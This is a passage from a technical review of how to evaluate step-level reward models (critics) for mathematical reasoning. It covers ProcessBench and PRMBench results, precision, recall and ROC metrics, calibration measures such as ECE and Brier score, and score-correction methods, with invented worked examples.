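| Omni-MATH | 14.0% | 41.9% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

On olympiad problems, Skywork-PRM-7B finds fewer than half as many errors as the other critic and rejects most flawless solutions, although it looks better at finding errors when judged on grade-school problems alone. Its grade-school threshold only partly explains the poor olympiad results. With the best threshold for Omni-MATH, it passed 58.1% of flawless solutions instead of 41.9%, but still found only 14.4% of errors.

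Labels taken from final answers also become less reliable as problems get harder. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human experts found an error in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. If a tester counts every solution with a right answer as good, a critic that predicts correctness will seem much more precise on hard problems than it is.

A benchmark's base rate may be a design choice too. Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, a balance that no real policy would produce on every kind of problem. A developer should therefore measure recall and the false positive rate separately for each level of difficulty, estimate the base rate from the steps the search generates, and calculate precision from all three.

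Precision and recall also need to be measured separately by depth, the number of steps already written. Suppose a test set has 600 good steps near the start of solutions and 100 beyond the tenth step. A critic that accepts 570 of the early steps and 60 of the late ones has an overall recall of 0.90, but its recall on late steps is only 0.60. Test sets often have far more early steps than late ones. In ProcessBench, 3.4% of the flawed GSM8K solutions have ten or more steps, compared with 29.2% of those from Omni-MATH, and a large share of errors occur in the first few steps.

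The effect of depth also differs between critics. Song and colleagues found that dedicated PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, detected errors better the later they came, while proprietary language models did about equally well at all depths. A table with three levels of difficulty and three ranges of depth is usually enough to reveal such patterns. Each entry should include the number of good and bad steps, because a recall estimate based on 20 steps is very uncertain.

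### Precision-recall and ROC curves

A single threshold gives one pair of values, and a curve plots the results for every threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers both recall and the false positive rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, while the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Here are four points for an invented critic at two base rates.

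| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision, b = 0.8 | Precision, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The ROC curve uses only the second and third columns, so it is the same at both base rates. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen good step scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. The area summarizes ranking, but it doesn't show how many accepted steps are bad. Even with an area of 0.9, most accepted steps can be bad if good steps are rare enough.

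A precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, which is the share of steps that are correct, so curves from test sets with different base rates can't be compared directly. A critic that scores steps at random has a precision equal to the base rate at every recall, so a precision of 0.6 can be poor on one test set and impressive on another. The curve also doesn't directly show how many bad steps the critic rejects, although rejecting them is a large part of the critic's purpose in a search that prunes.

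Neither curve measures calibration, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Both usually pool steps from many problems, while a search compares candidate steps for the same problem. A critic that gave higher scores to steps from easy problems, but couldn't separate good steps from bad within a problem, could still have a large area under its ROC curve. For beam search, averaging the areas calculated for each problem is more informative.

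### What ProcessBench's F1 measures

ProcessBench's "F1" is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions, not of precision and recall. The critic must identify the first incorrect step in a flawed solution and accept every step in a flawless one.

Suppose there are 100 flawed and 100 flawless solutions. A critic passes 90 of the flawless ones. Among the flawed ones, it finds the first error in 30, flags the wrong step in 40 and passes the other 30 as correct. Three different F1 scores follow:

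- ProcessBench's F1 is 2 × 0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 + 0.90) = 0.45.
- With "flawless" as the positive class, precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82.
- With "flawed" as the positive class, precision is 70/80 = 0.875, recall is 0.70 and F1 is 0.78.

*MPBench* (2025), which tests critics on problems with images, wrongly describes ProcessBench's metric as negative F1, the ordinary F1 with errors as the positive class. In the example, negative F1 would be 0.78, while ProcessBench's metric is 0.45.

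ProcessBench's score has two advantages: it doesn't change with the proportion of flawed solutions, and a critic that accepts everything scores zero. But it can't be converted into a false positive rate, because flagging the wrong step in a flawed solution counts as a complete failure, whether that step comes before or after the first error. In a search, flagging a step after the first error still stops the attempt eventually, while flagging one before it prunes a good step.

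Critics with the same F1 can also behave very differently. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, open language models prompted to act as critics, both had an F1 of 46.7. Llama-3.1-70B found 35.1% of errors and passed 69.9% of flawless solutions, while Llama-3.3-70B found 31.0% and passed 94.1%. A search that pruned the solutions they flagged would lose about 30% of flawless solutions with Llama-3.1-70B and 6% with Llama-3.3-70B.

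The share of flawless solutions a critic passes is not its recall on steps, because one rejected step fails the whole solution. The PRM800K critic passed 86.3% of flawless Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps. If its mistakes were independent, its recall per step would be about 0.863^(1/7.4) ≈ 0.98. Skywork-PRM-7B passed 41.9%, which gives a recall per step of about 0.89 on the same assumption.

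The labels are good but not perfect. Up to five experts labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. The dropped solutions probably include many of the most difficult ones. The first three experts all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained.

### ProcessBench results since 2024

All but the last row below come from Zheng and colleagues' original tests of December 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

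| Critic | Date | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Dec 2024 | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Dec 2024 | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM800K critic, 7B | Dec 2024 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Dec 2024 | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted | Dec 2024 | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues' best PRM, 14B | Dec 2025 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.5 |

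The critic that Rahman and colleagues trained on majority verdicts loses only 6 points between grade-school and olympiad problems, whereas the PRM800K critic loses 24. The older critic has a smaller base model and different labels, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone. Still, o1-mini, a general reasoning model that works through the solution before judging it, had scored 20 points higher a year earlier. But a search using o1-mini would have to run a long piece of reasoning for every candidate step.

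*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compares critics using a fixed threshold of 0.5 and takes the first step that scores below it as the error. The paper's new critic scored 9.2% higher than an ordinary supervised PRM trained in the same setup. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in early 2025, by 4.2% on the MATH subset. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result, helped by much more step-level training data.

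### PRMBench and the gap between steps and answers

Song and colleagues built PRMBench to find out which kinds of error critics miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to include a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels in nine categories.

| Group | Category | What the critic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Detect unnecessary steps |
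| | Non-circular logic | Detect reasoning that returns to an earlier step |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | Detect statements that contradict known facts |
| | Step consistency | Detect steps that contradict each other |
| | Domain consistency | Detect rules applied where they don't hold |
| | Confidence invariance | Detect false statements made with great confidence |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | Detect missing conditions or assumptions |
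| | Deception resistance | Detect subtly altered statements that look right |
| | Multi-solution consistency | Accept several correct solutions to one problem |

PRMBench defines a good step more strictly than ProcessBench does, counting a true but redundant step as bad. Open PRMs averaged 51.7 on simplicity and 60.0 on soundness. Their 69.7 on sensitivity is misleading because it averages scores of 54.4 and 59.5 with 95.3 on multi-solution consistency, a category with no errors to find. The best models overall, o1-mini and Gemini-2-thinking, reached 68.8, compared with 83.8 for human volunteers. GPT-4o wrote the errors, so they may differ from those a policy makes by itself.

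Song and colleagues also used seven PRMs for best-of-8 selection and compared the results with the models' PRMScores. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Somers' D, which here runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It was −0.05, so a critic's PRMScore was almost unrelated to how well it selected answers. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, at 47.0, but selected correct answers 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had a PRMScore of 65.5 and selected correct answers 73.4% of the time.

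They take this as a sign that critics give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. They may be right, but the evidence is limited to seven critics, whose average accuracy in best-of-8 selection ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. An accuracy near 74% measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance alone could change the critics' ranking.

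Li and colleagues similarly report that adding a reliability estimate to a PRM raised best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard PRM, depending on the base model, but they say only that error detection was preserved. Their selection rule also penalises steps with unreliable scores, so it can select better answers without detecting errors better.

### Critical steps in search agents

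Precision and recall can be harder to define outside mathematics. In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching and reading web pages, often in 30 or more steps. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to pick out the critical steps, which provide or preserve evidence for the final answer. Like the critic of computer-use actions described earlier, the model works only on finished attempts.

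The test used questions with a known list of evidence documents and included only attempts that reached the correct answer. A selected step counted as truly critical if the text returned by the tool included at least one listed document. Precision was 0.985. Recall, which was measured over documents rather than steps, was 0.798. This is the average share of listed documents that appeared in the selected steps. The agent had found only 82.3% of the listed documents on average, so no selection of steps could have raised recall above 0.823.

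Precision counts steps and recall counts documents, so the two can't be combined into an F1 score or used in the base-rate formula. The precision is also hard to interpret because Mo and colleagues don't report the share of all steps that contain a listed document. If most steps contain one, selecting steps at random would also give a high precision.

Their results for the same model before training show how failed outputs can lower recall without lowering precision. On a larger set of attempts, its precision was 0.936 but its recall was only 0.275. It produced a readable list of steps for just 38.7% of attempts, and each failure counted as zero recall but added no steps to the precision calculation. Average recall on the attempts with a readable list was therefore about 0.275/0.387 ≈ 0.71, so much of the low recall came from formatting failures.

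Mo and colleagues report an average recall of 0.798 for the trained model, but they also report that the selected steps covered every listed document in 85.6% of attempts. Each of those attempts has a recall of 1, so average recall should be at least 0.856. At least one of the two figures must not have been calculated with the formula printed for it.

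## Measuring calibration

To test calibration, a developer needs a sample of scored prefixes and, for each one, a measurement of the event that the score predicts. Both should come from the setting where the developer will use the critic, because a critic can match the observed frequencies for one policy and badly overestimate them for another.

### Collecting and grouping the scores

The prefixes should come from the policy and search that the developer intends to run. Prefixes cut from ordinary solutions are a poor substitute for those in a beam search, which has already discarded low-scoring candidates. The sample should also have the same mix of early and late steps, and of easy and hard problems, as the search. Otherwise, an overestimate on hard problems may cancel an underestimate on easy ones in the test but not when the critic is used in the search.

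The observed outcomes come from rollouts for a critic of success and from human or judge labels for a critic of correctness. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tested critics of success on questions about images. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote solutions, from which the team drew 1,000 prefixes for each of four benchmarks. The same model completed each prefix 16 times, making 64,000 rollouts. Another language model checked the final answers.

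Next, a program sorts the prefixes into groups by score, often ten groups of equal width, and calculates each group's mean score and observed frequency. Grouping by observed frequency instead would show errors the critic didn't make. Suppose a critic correctly scores 100 prefixes at 0.5, and the policy completes each one eight times. By chance, about 14 of the prefixes will have six or more successful completions, and the critic will seem to have underestimated them.

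Here is an invented test with 100 prefixes, ten rollouts from each, and only three groups.

| Score range | Prefixes | Mean score | Observed success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated critic's points lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the diagonal are overestimates and points above it are underestimates.

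In this example, the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal because the scores are too extreme. They run from 0.20 to 0.90, while the success rate runs only from 0.26 to 0.60. A line parallel to the diagonal but below it would mean that the critic overestimates success by the same amount at every score, and a horizontal line would mean that its scores are unrelated to success. The diagram should also show how many prefixes each group contains, because a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few.

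### Four summary figures

The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap by the group's share of the prefixes:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |m_b − f_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the n prefixes, m_b is its mean score and f_b is its observed frequency. In the example, this is 0.50 × 0.06 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.12.

The average calibration error is the unweighted mean of |m_b − f_b| over all groups that contain at least one prefix, which here is (0.06 + 0.10 + 0.30) / 3 ≈ 0.15. It exceeds the ECE because the largest gap is in the smallest group. Weighting groups equally can be useful because high-scoring prefixes may be rare but are the ones that a search continues.

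The Brier score needs no groups. If prefix i has score s_i and measured success rate q_i, then

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (s_i − q_i)².

The positive Brier score, which Qiao and colleagues take from Park and colleagues, counts only overestimates:

positive Brier score = (1/n) × Σ max(s_i − q_i, 0)².

For three prefixes with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04. The Brier score is 0.14/3 ≈ 0.047. The third score is an underestimate, so the positive Brier score is 0.10/3 ≈ 0.033. The difference between the two Brier scores is the part of the error that comes from underestimates.

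### How the figures can mislead

A useless critic can have an ECE of zero. If 60% of steps are good and the critic scores every step at 0.6, all the steps fall into one group, whose mean score and observed frequency of good steps are both 0.6. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but doesn't use it to decide which critic is better. It relies on the Brier score and on log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability the critic gave to the actual outcome). Against yes-or-no labels, the constant critic's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, whereas a critic that scored every good step at 1 and every bad step at 0 would have a Brier score of zero. However, the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate good steps from bad, so a change in it can come from either or both.

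The ECE also depends on how the prefixes are grouped. Merging the two lower groups in the example gives a group of 80 prefixes whose mean score and observed frequency are both 0.3125, because the underestimates and overestimates cancel. The ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.06, although no score has changed. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore treats the grouped formula as an approximation.

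Using more groups reduces this cancelling but adds noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated critic has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the test set has 1,000 steps with one yes-or-no label each. With ten groups, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03, and with fifty, about 0.07. ECEs are comparable only if they use the same grouping and similar sample sizes.

The average calibration error is sensitive to nearly empty groups. If one group has 990 prefixes and a gap of 0.02, and another has ten prefixes and a gap of 0.40, the ECE is 0.024 but the average calibration error is 0.21. The positive Brier score favors pessimistic critics. A critic that scores every prefix at 0 never overestimates, so it gets the best possible positive Brier score, 0.

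### Rollout noise

A measured success rate is itself an estimate. If a prefix has success probability p and the policy completes it N times, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the measured rate has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. For a critic that gives the prefix a score of s, the expected squared difference between the score and the measured rate is therefore

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

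The first term is the critic's error and the second is measurement noise. A perfect critic has s = p, so only the noise remains. With p = 0.5 and eight rollouts, the noise is 0.25/8 ≈ 0.031, so a perfect critic tested on many such prefixes would have a Brier score of about 0.031. Half of that would appear in the positive Brier score, as if the critic tended to overestimate.

The noise is 0.016 with 16 rollouts and 0.25 with one, so Brier scores calculated from single outcomes can't be compared with those calculated from rates over many rollouts. A developer can remove the noise on average by subtracting the mean of q(1 − q)/(N − 1) over all prefixes from the Brier score, where q is a prefix's measured rate and N is its number of rollouts.

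Rollout noise affects the ECE much less, because it averages out within groups. In a group of 100 prefixes with success probability 0.5 and eight rollouts each, the observed frequency comes from 800 rollouts and is typically off by about 0.014. With only ten prefixes, the typical error is about 0.045. For a fixed number of rollouts, many prefixes with a few rollouts each therefore give a more reliable ECE than a few prefixes with many, and they also represent the search better.

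### Testing against the right event and policy

A calibration test should compare a critic's scores with the event the critic was trained to predict. In the earlier remainder problem, the squaring step is correct but has a success probability of 0.05. A score of 0.95 is appropriate for a critic that predicts correctness, but a test against rollouts would count it as an overestimate of 0.90.

The same applies to critics trained on hard labels, such as the earlier one that gave a score of 0.57 to a prefix with a success probability of 0.1. That score is calibrated as the probability that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, but it is much too high as the probability that the next rollout succeeds. If the search needs the second probability, the developer should still test the critic's scores against it. A large gap in that test shows that the critic was trained on the wrong target, not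 that it learned its target badly.

Policies matter for critics of success. Qiao and colleagues split the error into two parts. If s is the score, p₁ the success probability under the policy that produced the training labels and p₂ the success probability under the policy in use, then

s − p₂ = (s − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂).

With s = 0.80, p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.50, the critic is off by only 0.05 on the policy it learned from, but changing the policy adds another 0.25. More training on the old policy's rollouts can't remove that added 0.25.

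To see both parts, they trained an ordinary PRM on rollout labels. On held-out prefixes from a dataset used in training, with labels from the same rollout policies, its errors were centred near zero but varied from prefix to prefix. On geometry problems from a dataset left out of training, the errors were considerably larger. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter policy generated the rollouts, the scores were too high on average, and the overestimate was larger on unfamiliar problems. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that common PRMs overestimate success.

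Their own critic, BayesianPRM, is designed to correct for both parts. It has several output heads on one language model, and each head estimates the chance of success. A small network learns from held-out rollout counts how much weight to give each head for a given prefix. The program then shifts the weights towards the lower estimates. It multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's estimate and β sets the strength of the shift, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, two equally weighted heads with estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 would average 0.60. With β = 0.4, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the score falls to 0.51.

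The table gives averages over the four image benchmarks, with ten equal-width groups and three training runs per critic. BetaPRM is Li and colleagues' PRM with a reliability estimate, and DreamPRM gives different weights to different kinds of training data. All four critics use the same base model.

| Critic | Brier | Positive Brier | ECE | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 0.2090 | 0.1945 | 0.2567 | 0.2072 |
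| BetaPRM | 0.2251 | 0.2147 | 0.2858 | 0.2124 |
| DreamPRM | 0.2301 | 0.2239 | 0.2863 | 0.2321 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.1731 | 0.1476 | 0.1857 | 0.1675 |

BayesianPRM is best on every measure, and rollout noise can't explain its lead. With 16 rollouts, noise adds at most 0.016 to a Brier score, and it adds the same expected amount for every critic tested on the same prefixes. The improvement comes entirely from fewer or smaller overestimates. The error from underestimates, which is the Brier score minus the positive Brier score, rose from 0.0145 for the standard PRM to 0.0255 for BayesianPRM. A search that prunes at a fixed threshold might therefore discard more good prefixes with the better-calibrated critic.

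The critics are also still far from calibrated. An ECE of 0.19 means that scores miss the observed frequency by 19 percentage points on average. Without a critic, the policy answered 29.9% of questions correctly on MathVision, its hardest benchmark. If the tested prefixes had a similar average success rate, a critic that always gave a score of 0.30 would have a Brier score of at most 0.21. BayesianPRM is clearly better than that, at 0.141, but the standard PRM is barely better, at 0.203, and the other two critics are worse, at 0.238 and 0.246.

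Better calibration brought a smaller gain in accuracy when choosing answers. In best-of-16 selection, average accuracy was 56.5% with BayesianPRM, 55.0% with the standard PRM and 54.3% with a majority vote.

### Calibration among selected candidates

A critic can be calibrated over all candidates and still overestimate the ones a search selects. A candidate may have the highest score because it is good or because the critic overestimated it, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate tends to favor overestimated ones.

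Suppose a policy writes ten solutions to an easy problem, all correct, and ten to a hard problem, all wrong. The critic scores every solution to the easy problem at 0.9. On the hard problem, it scores nine solutions near 0 and one at 0.9. Of the 20 solutions, 11 have a score of 0.9 and ten of those (91%) are correct, so the critic looks well calibrated. But best-of-10 selection returns one solution per problem, both with a score of 0.9, and only half are correct.

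Best-of-N ECE measures this directly. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) run best-of-N selection on each test problem, record the selected answer's score and correctness, and calculate the ECE from these pairs alone. Their critic scores final answers instead of steps. Its input combines the policy's internal representations of all N answers, so an answer's score can depend on how it compares with the others. In the example above, that could help the critic give a lower score to the answer that differs from the rest.

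With 16 candidates per problem, the critic's expected calibration error (ECE) on the hard Omni-MATH benchmark was 0.127 over all candidates and 0.178 over the selected ones. On the easier MATH problems, the two were almost equal, at 0.113 and 0.116. The Omni-MATH difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the ECE over selected candidates had a standard deviation of 0.033 across five training runs.

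A simpler critic, which scores each answer separately, became less reliable as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 64. Its Brier score on the selected MATH answers rose by about a quarter, even though the accuracy of those answers improved from 72.0% to 74.3%. The Brier score of the critic that reads all the answers together hardly changed. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a correct answer, but also a wrong one that the critic overestimates.

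A developer can adapt the same test to steps by running the intended beam search, saving the scores of the prefixes that survive each round, sampling rollouts from those prefixes and calculating a separate ECE. If this ECE is much higher than the ECE over all candidates, the scores of surviving prefixes shouldn't be read as probabilities without a correction.

### Correcting the scores

A developer can often improve calibration without retraining the critic by fitting a function that converts its scores into better probabilities. Fitting this function requires held-out problems, as does choosing a threshold.

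**Temperature scaling** has a single parameter, the temperature T. It converts a score s into its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), divides the logit by T, and converts the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.33. Values of T above 1 move scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 move them away from it. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the value of T, so temperature scaling can't correct the middle group in the three-group example, where the mean score was 0.50 and the success rate was 0.40.

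Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a and then adds a second parameter, b, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. With a = 0.4 and b = −0.47, scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 become 0.26, 0.38 and 0.60, close to the observed frequencies of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.60.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the observed frequency doesn't fall as the score rises. A program lists the outcomes in order of score, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the program replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no value falls. For five steps, the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This method can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs many more labels than temperature or Platt scaling. With only five labels, the example gives one step a 0% chance of being good and two steps a 100% chance.

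These corrections change calibration but barely change ranking. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, as does Platt scaling when a is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses two scores, but it can create ties, as it did for the second and third steps above. If the developer passes the pruning threshold through the same function, the search accepts the same steps as before, apart from any ties at the threshold. If the threshold keeps its old value, the search may accept different steps.

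Temperature scaling can change the ranking of whole solutions when each solution's score is the product of its step scores. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.7 and 0.7. The products are 0.45 and 0.49, so the second solution ranks higher. After temperature scaling with T = 2, the products are about 0.375 and 0.365, so the first solution ranks higher.

### How many labels a correction needs

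Agnihotri and Kapoor tested Platt scaling on step scores. They work for FuturixAI, which built the main critic in their study. The critic is a 26-billion-parameter "decision model" that takes a question and a list of possible answers and outputs a probability for each answer. They asked it whether each step was correct, once with the options in each order, and averaged the two results before scaling.

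The test used ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, which contain 16,548 labelled steps. In each of 20 random splits, the scaling was fitted on labelled solutions from one half and tested on the other. "100 labels" means 100 labelled solutions, or roughly 490 labelled steps. The comparison models were Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the decision model's base model, used as a judge without the extra training.

| Critic | Labelled solutions | Area under ROC curve | Brier | ECE |
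|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from the base model | 0 | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Judge from the base model | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| Decision model | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

Scaling reduced the decision model's ECE from 0.073 to 0.011 and left its ROC area unchanged. The base-model judge's ECE fell even more, from 0.211 to 0.015. After scaling, the three critics have nearly the same ECE, but their Brier scores still differ because the decision model is better at separating correct steps from incorrect ones.

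Random splits are a favourable test because the labelled and test solutions have the same mix of problems. In another experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor used the decision model to score final answers while a small policy trained on problems it mostly failed. They had fitted the scaling on 1,024 answers of mixed difficulty from other models. On these hard problems, the mean score was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.11. The decision model still ranked answers well, with an ROC area of 0.89.

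Refitting the scaling on about a hundred labelled hard answers has been proposed but not yet tested. The closest evidence comes from programming problems, where the scaling fitted on mathematics gave an ECE of 0.142. Refitting it with 100 labelled programming answers reduced this to 0.090, which is still about eight times the ECE for steps on ProcessBench.

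## Why a well-calibrated critic can miss good steps

A perfectly calibrated critic can still reject most of the good steps. If 40% of the steps it scores at 0.4 are good, the critic is calibrated at that score, but a search with a threshold of 0.5 drops all of these steps, including the good ones. Recall depends on how many of the good steps score below the threshold, which calibration does not determine.

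### Precision and recall of a calibrated score

Suppose a calibrated critic scores 100 steps at 0.7. About 70 of them are good, and 70 is also the sum of their scores. The same holds for any set of steps selected by score alone, so the sum of the scores gives the expected number of good steps in the set. Accepting every step at or above a threshold t is one such selection. If s is a step's score, then on average

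precision = (sum of s over accepted steps) / (number of accepted steps)

recall = (sum of s over accepted steps) / (sum of s over all steps).

Precision is therefore the mean score of the accepted steps, just as the base rate is the mean score of all steps.

A calibrated critic's precision can't fall below the threshold t, because every accepted step scores at least t. Recall has a guaranteed minimum only if the base rate b is above t. In the worst case, the accepted steps all score 1 and the rejected steps all score just under t, which gives a recall of (b − t) / (b(1 − t)). For example, the minimum is 0.75 when the base rate is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. At the same threshold, recall can be close to zero if the base rate is 0.5 or less, and hard problems tend to have low base rates.

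The four invented critics below are all calibrated and have a base rate of 0.5. They differ only in how their scores are spread.

| Spread of scores | Precision, t = 0.5 | Recall, t = 0.5 | Precision, t = 0.7 | Recall, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none accepted | 0 |
| Evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | none accepted | 0 |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
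| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a critic gives every step the same score, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall is 1, the same as that of a critic that never makes a mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces its recall to 0, although its scores and their calibration haven't changed.

With these formulas, a developer can estimate precision and recall from the scores alone, without labels, but the estimates can be poor even when the expected calibration error (ECE) is small. If no score group straddles the threshold, precision can differ from its estimate, the mean score of the accepted steps, by as much as the ECE divided by the share of steps accepted. For example, if the ECE is 0.03 and the critic accepts 10% of steps, the precision estimate could be off by 0.30.

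Recall estimated from a critic's scores is least reliable when the critic rejects nearly everything. Suppose a critic accepts 100 steps scored at 0.90, of which 90 are good, and rejects 900 steps scored at 0.02, of which 45 are good. The scores imply 90 + 18 = 108 good steps and a recall of 90/108 = 0.83. There are actually 135 good steps, so recall is 90/135 = 0.67, even though the ECE is only 0.027.

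### Two critics with opposite faults

Two invented critics score the same 1,000 steps, 500 of them good. The threshold is 0.5.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted steps | 200 at 0.90, 180 good | 726 at 0.95, 450 good |
| Rejected steps | 800 at 0.40, 320 good | 274 at 0.05, 50 good |
| ECE | 0 | 0.28 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.04 | 0.55 |

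Critic A's scores match the observed frequencies exactly, but it rejects 320 of the 500 good steps. Critic B's scores are 0.33 too high for the steps it accepts and 0.13 too low for the steps it rejects, yet it rejects only 50 good steps.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises A's recall to 1, but A then accepts every step and its precision falls to 0.50, the same as having no critic. No intermediate threshold would help, because 800 steps have the same score.

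B's high recall doesn't come from its poor calibration. A developer can reduce its ECE to zero by replacing scores of 0.95 with 0.62 and scores of 0.05 with 0.18. At a threshold of 0.5, the search still accepts the same 726 steps, so precision stays at 0.62 and recall at 0.90. A is also calibrated, but its recall is 0.36. If the threshold rises to 0.7, the corrected B rejects every step, while A still accepts its 200.

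Calibrating a critic's scores can reduce its recall. Suppose a critic scores 300 steps at 0.8, 500 at 0.6 and 200 at 0.1, and the fractions of correct steps in these groups are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the critic accepts 800 steps, with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.95. If its scores are corrected to match those fractions, the middle group falls below the threshold, which raises precision to 0.70 but lowers recall to 0.49.

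A identifies a small group of steps that are nearly all good, while B identifies a small group that are mostly bad. To reach B's recall of 0.90, a search using A would also have to accept 675 of the 800 lower-scoring steps at random, and its precision would be 0.51 instead of B's 0.62. B can't match A's precision of 0.90 at any threshold, because only 62% of the steps in its highest-scoring group are good.

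### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate good steps from bad, but it is possible to measure the two separately. For yes-or-no labels, with steps grouped by score,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance.

If group b contains n_b of the n steps, with mean score m_b and observed frequency f_b, and f is the base rate, the three terms are:

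- *Calibration error:* Σ (n_b / n) × (m_b − f_b)². This is like the ECE, except that it squares each gap.
- *Resolution:* Σ (n_b / n) × (f_b − f)², which is high when some groups are mostly good and others mostly bad.
- *Outcome variance:* f × (1 − f), which depends only on the base rate.

A critic that scores every step at the base rate has zero calibration error and zero resolution. For any calibrated critic, resolution is the variance of the scores.

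| | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| Critic B | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0.296 |
| Critic B, corrected | 0 | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0.212 |

A and B have almost the same resolution, so A's recall of 0.36 doesn't mean its scores contain much less information than B's. Much of the difference in recall comes from where the threshold falls relative to their scores. But resolution is a single number, so it can't show whether a critic is better at identifying very good steps, like A, or very bad ones, like B.

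Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, credit this split to research on weather forecasting from the 1970s and apply it to language models' confidence in their final answers. They tested five small models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual questions and mathematics, using three signals:

- *Stated confidence:* the model chooses one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed table converts the label into a probability.
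- *Internal probe:* a simple classifier reads the model's internal state before it starts to answer.
- *Sampling agreement:* the model answers the question ten times, and the signal measures how far the answers agree.

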